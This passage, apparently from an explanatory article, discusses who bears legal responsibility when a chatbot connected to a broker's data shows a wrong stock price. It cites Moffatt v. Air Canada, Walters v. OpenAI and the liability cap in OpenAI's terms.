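Responsibility is harder to assign when a broker connects its data to a general chatbot, as Bajaj Broking has done with ChatGPT. If the broker sends an old quote, the error is the broker's, but if the model replaces a correct quote with a price from memory, the broker can reasonably argue that its own system worked. The customer sees only one answer, so both companies would need to keep records of what the broker sent and what the chatbot displayed.

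### What courts have decided about other wrong answers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's website chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its argument that he should have checked another page of the website, which gave the correct rule. A broker whose own assistant misstates a price might face similar reasoning, although the case involved only a few hundred Canadian dollars and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

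In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled against a radio host who had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that the host had embezzled money. The court took into account that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. This was a defamation case, and an investor would have to rely on different law, but the ruling suggests that a warning may help the developer in court even if it doesn't change what users do.

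OpenAI's terms could also limit what an investor recovers. For users outside Europe, the December 2024 version caps the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 under those terms. An investor would also have to show that they relied on the wrong price, which would be difficult if their broker had displayed the right one before they confirmed the order.
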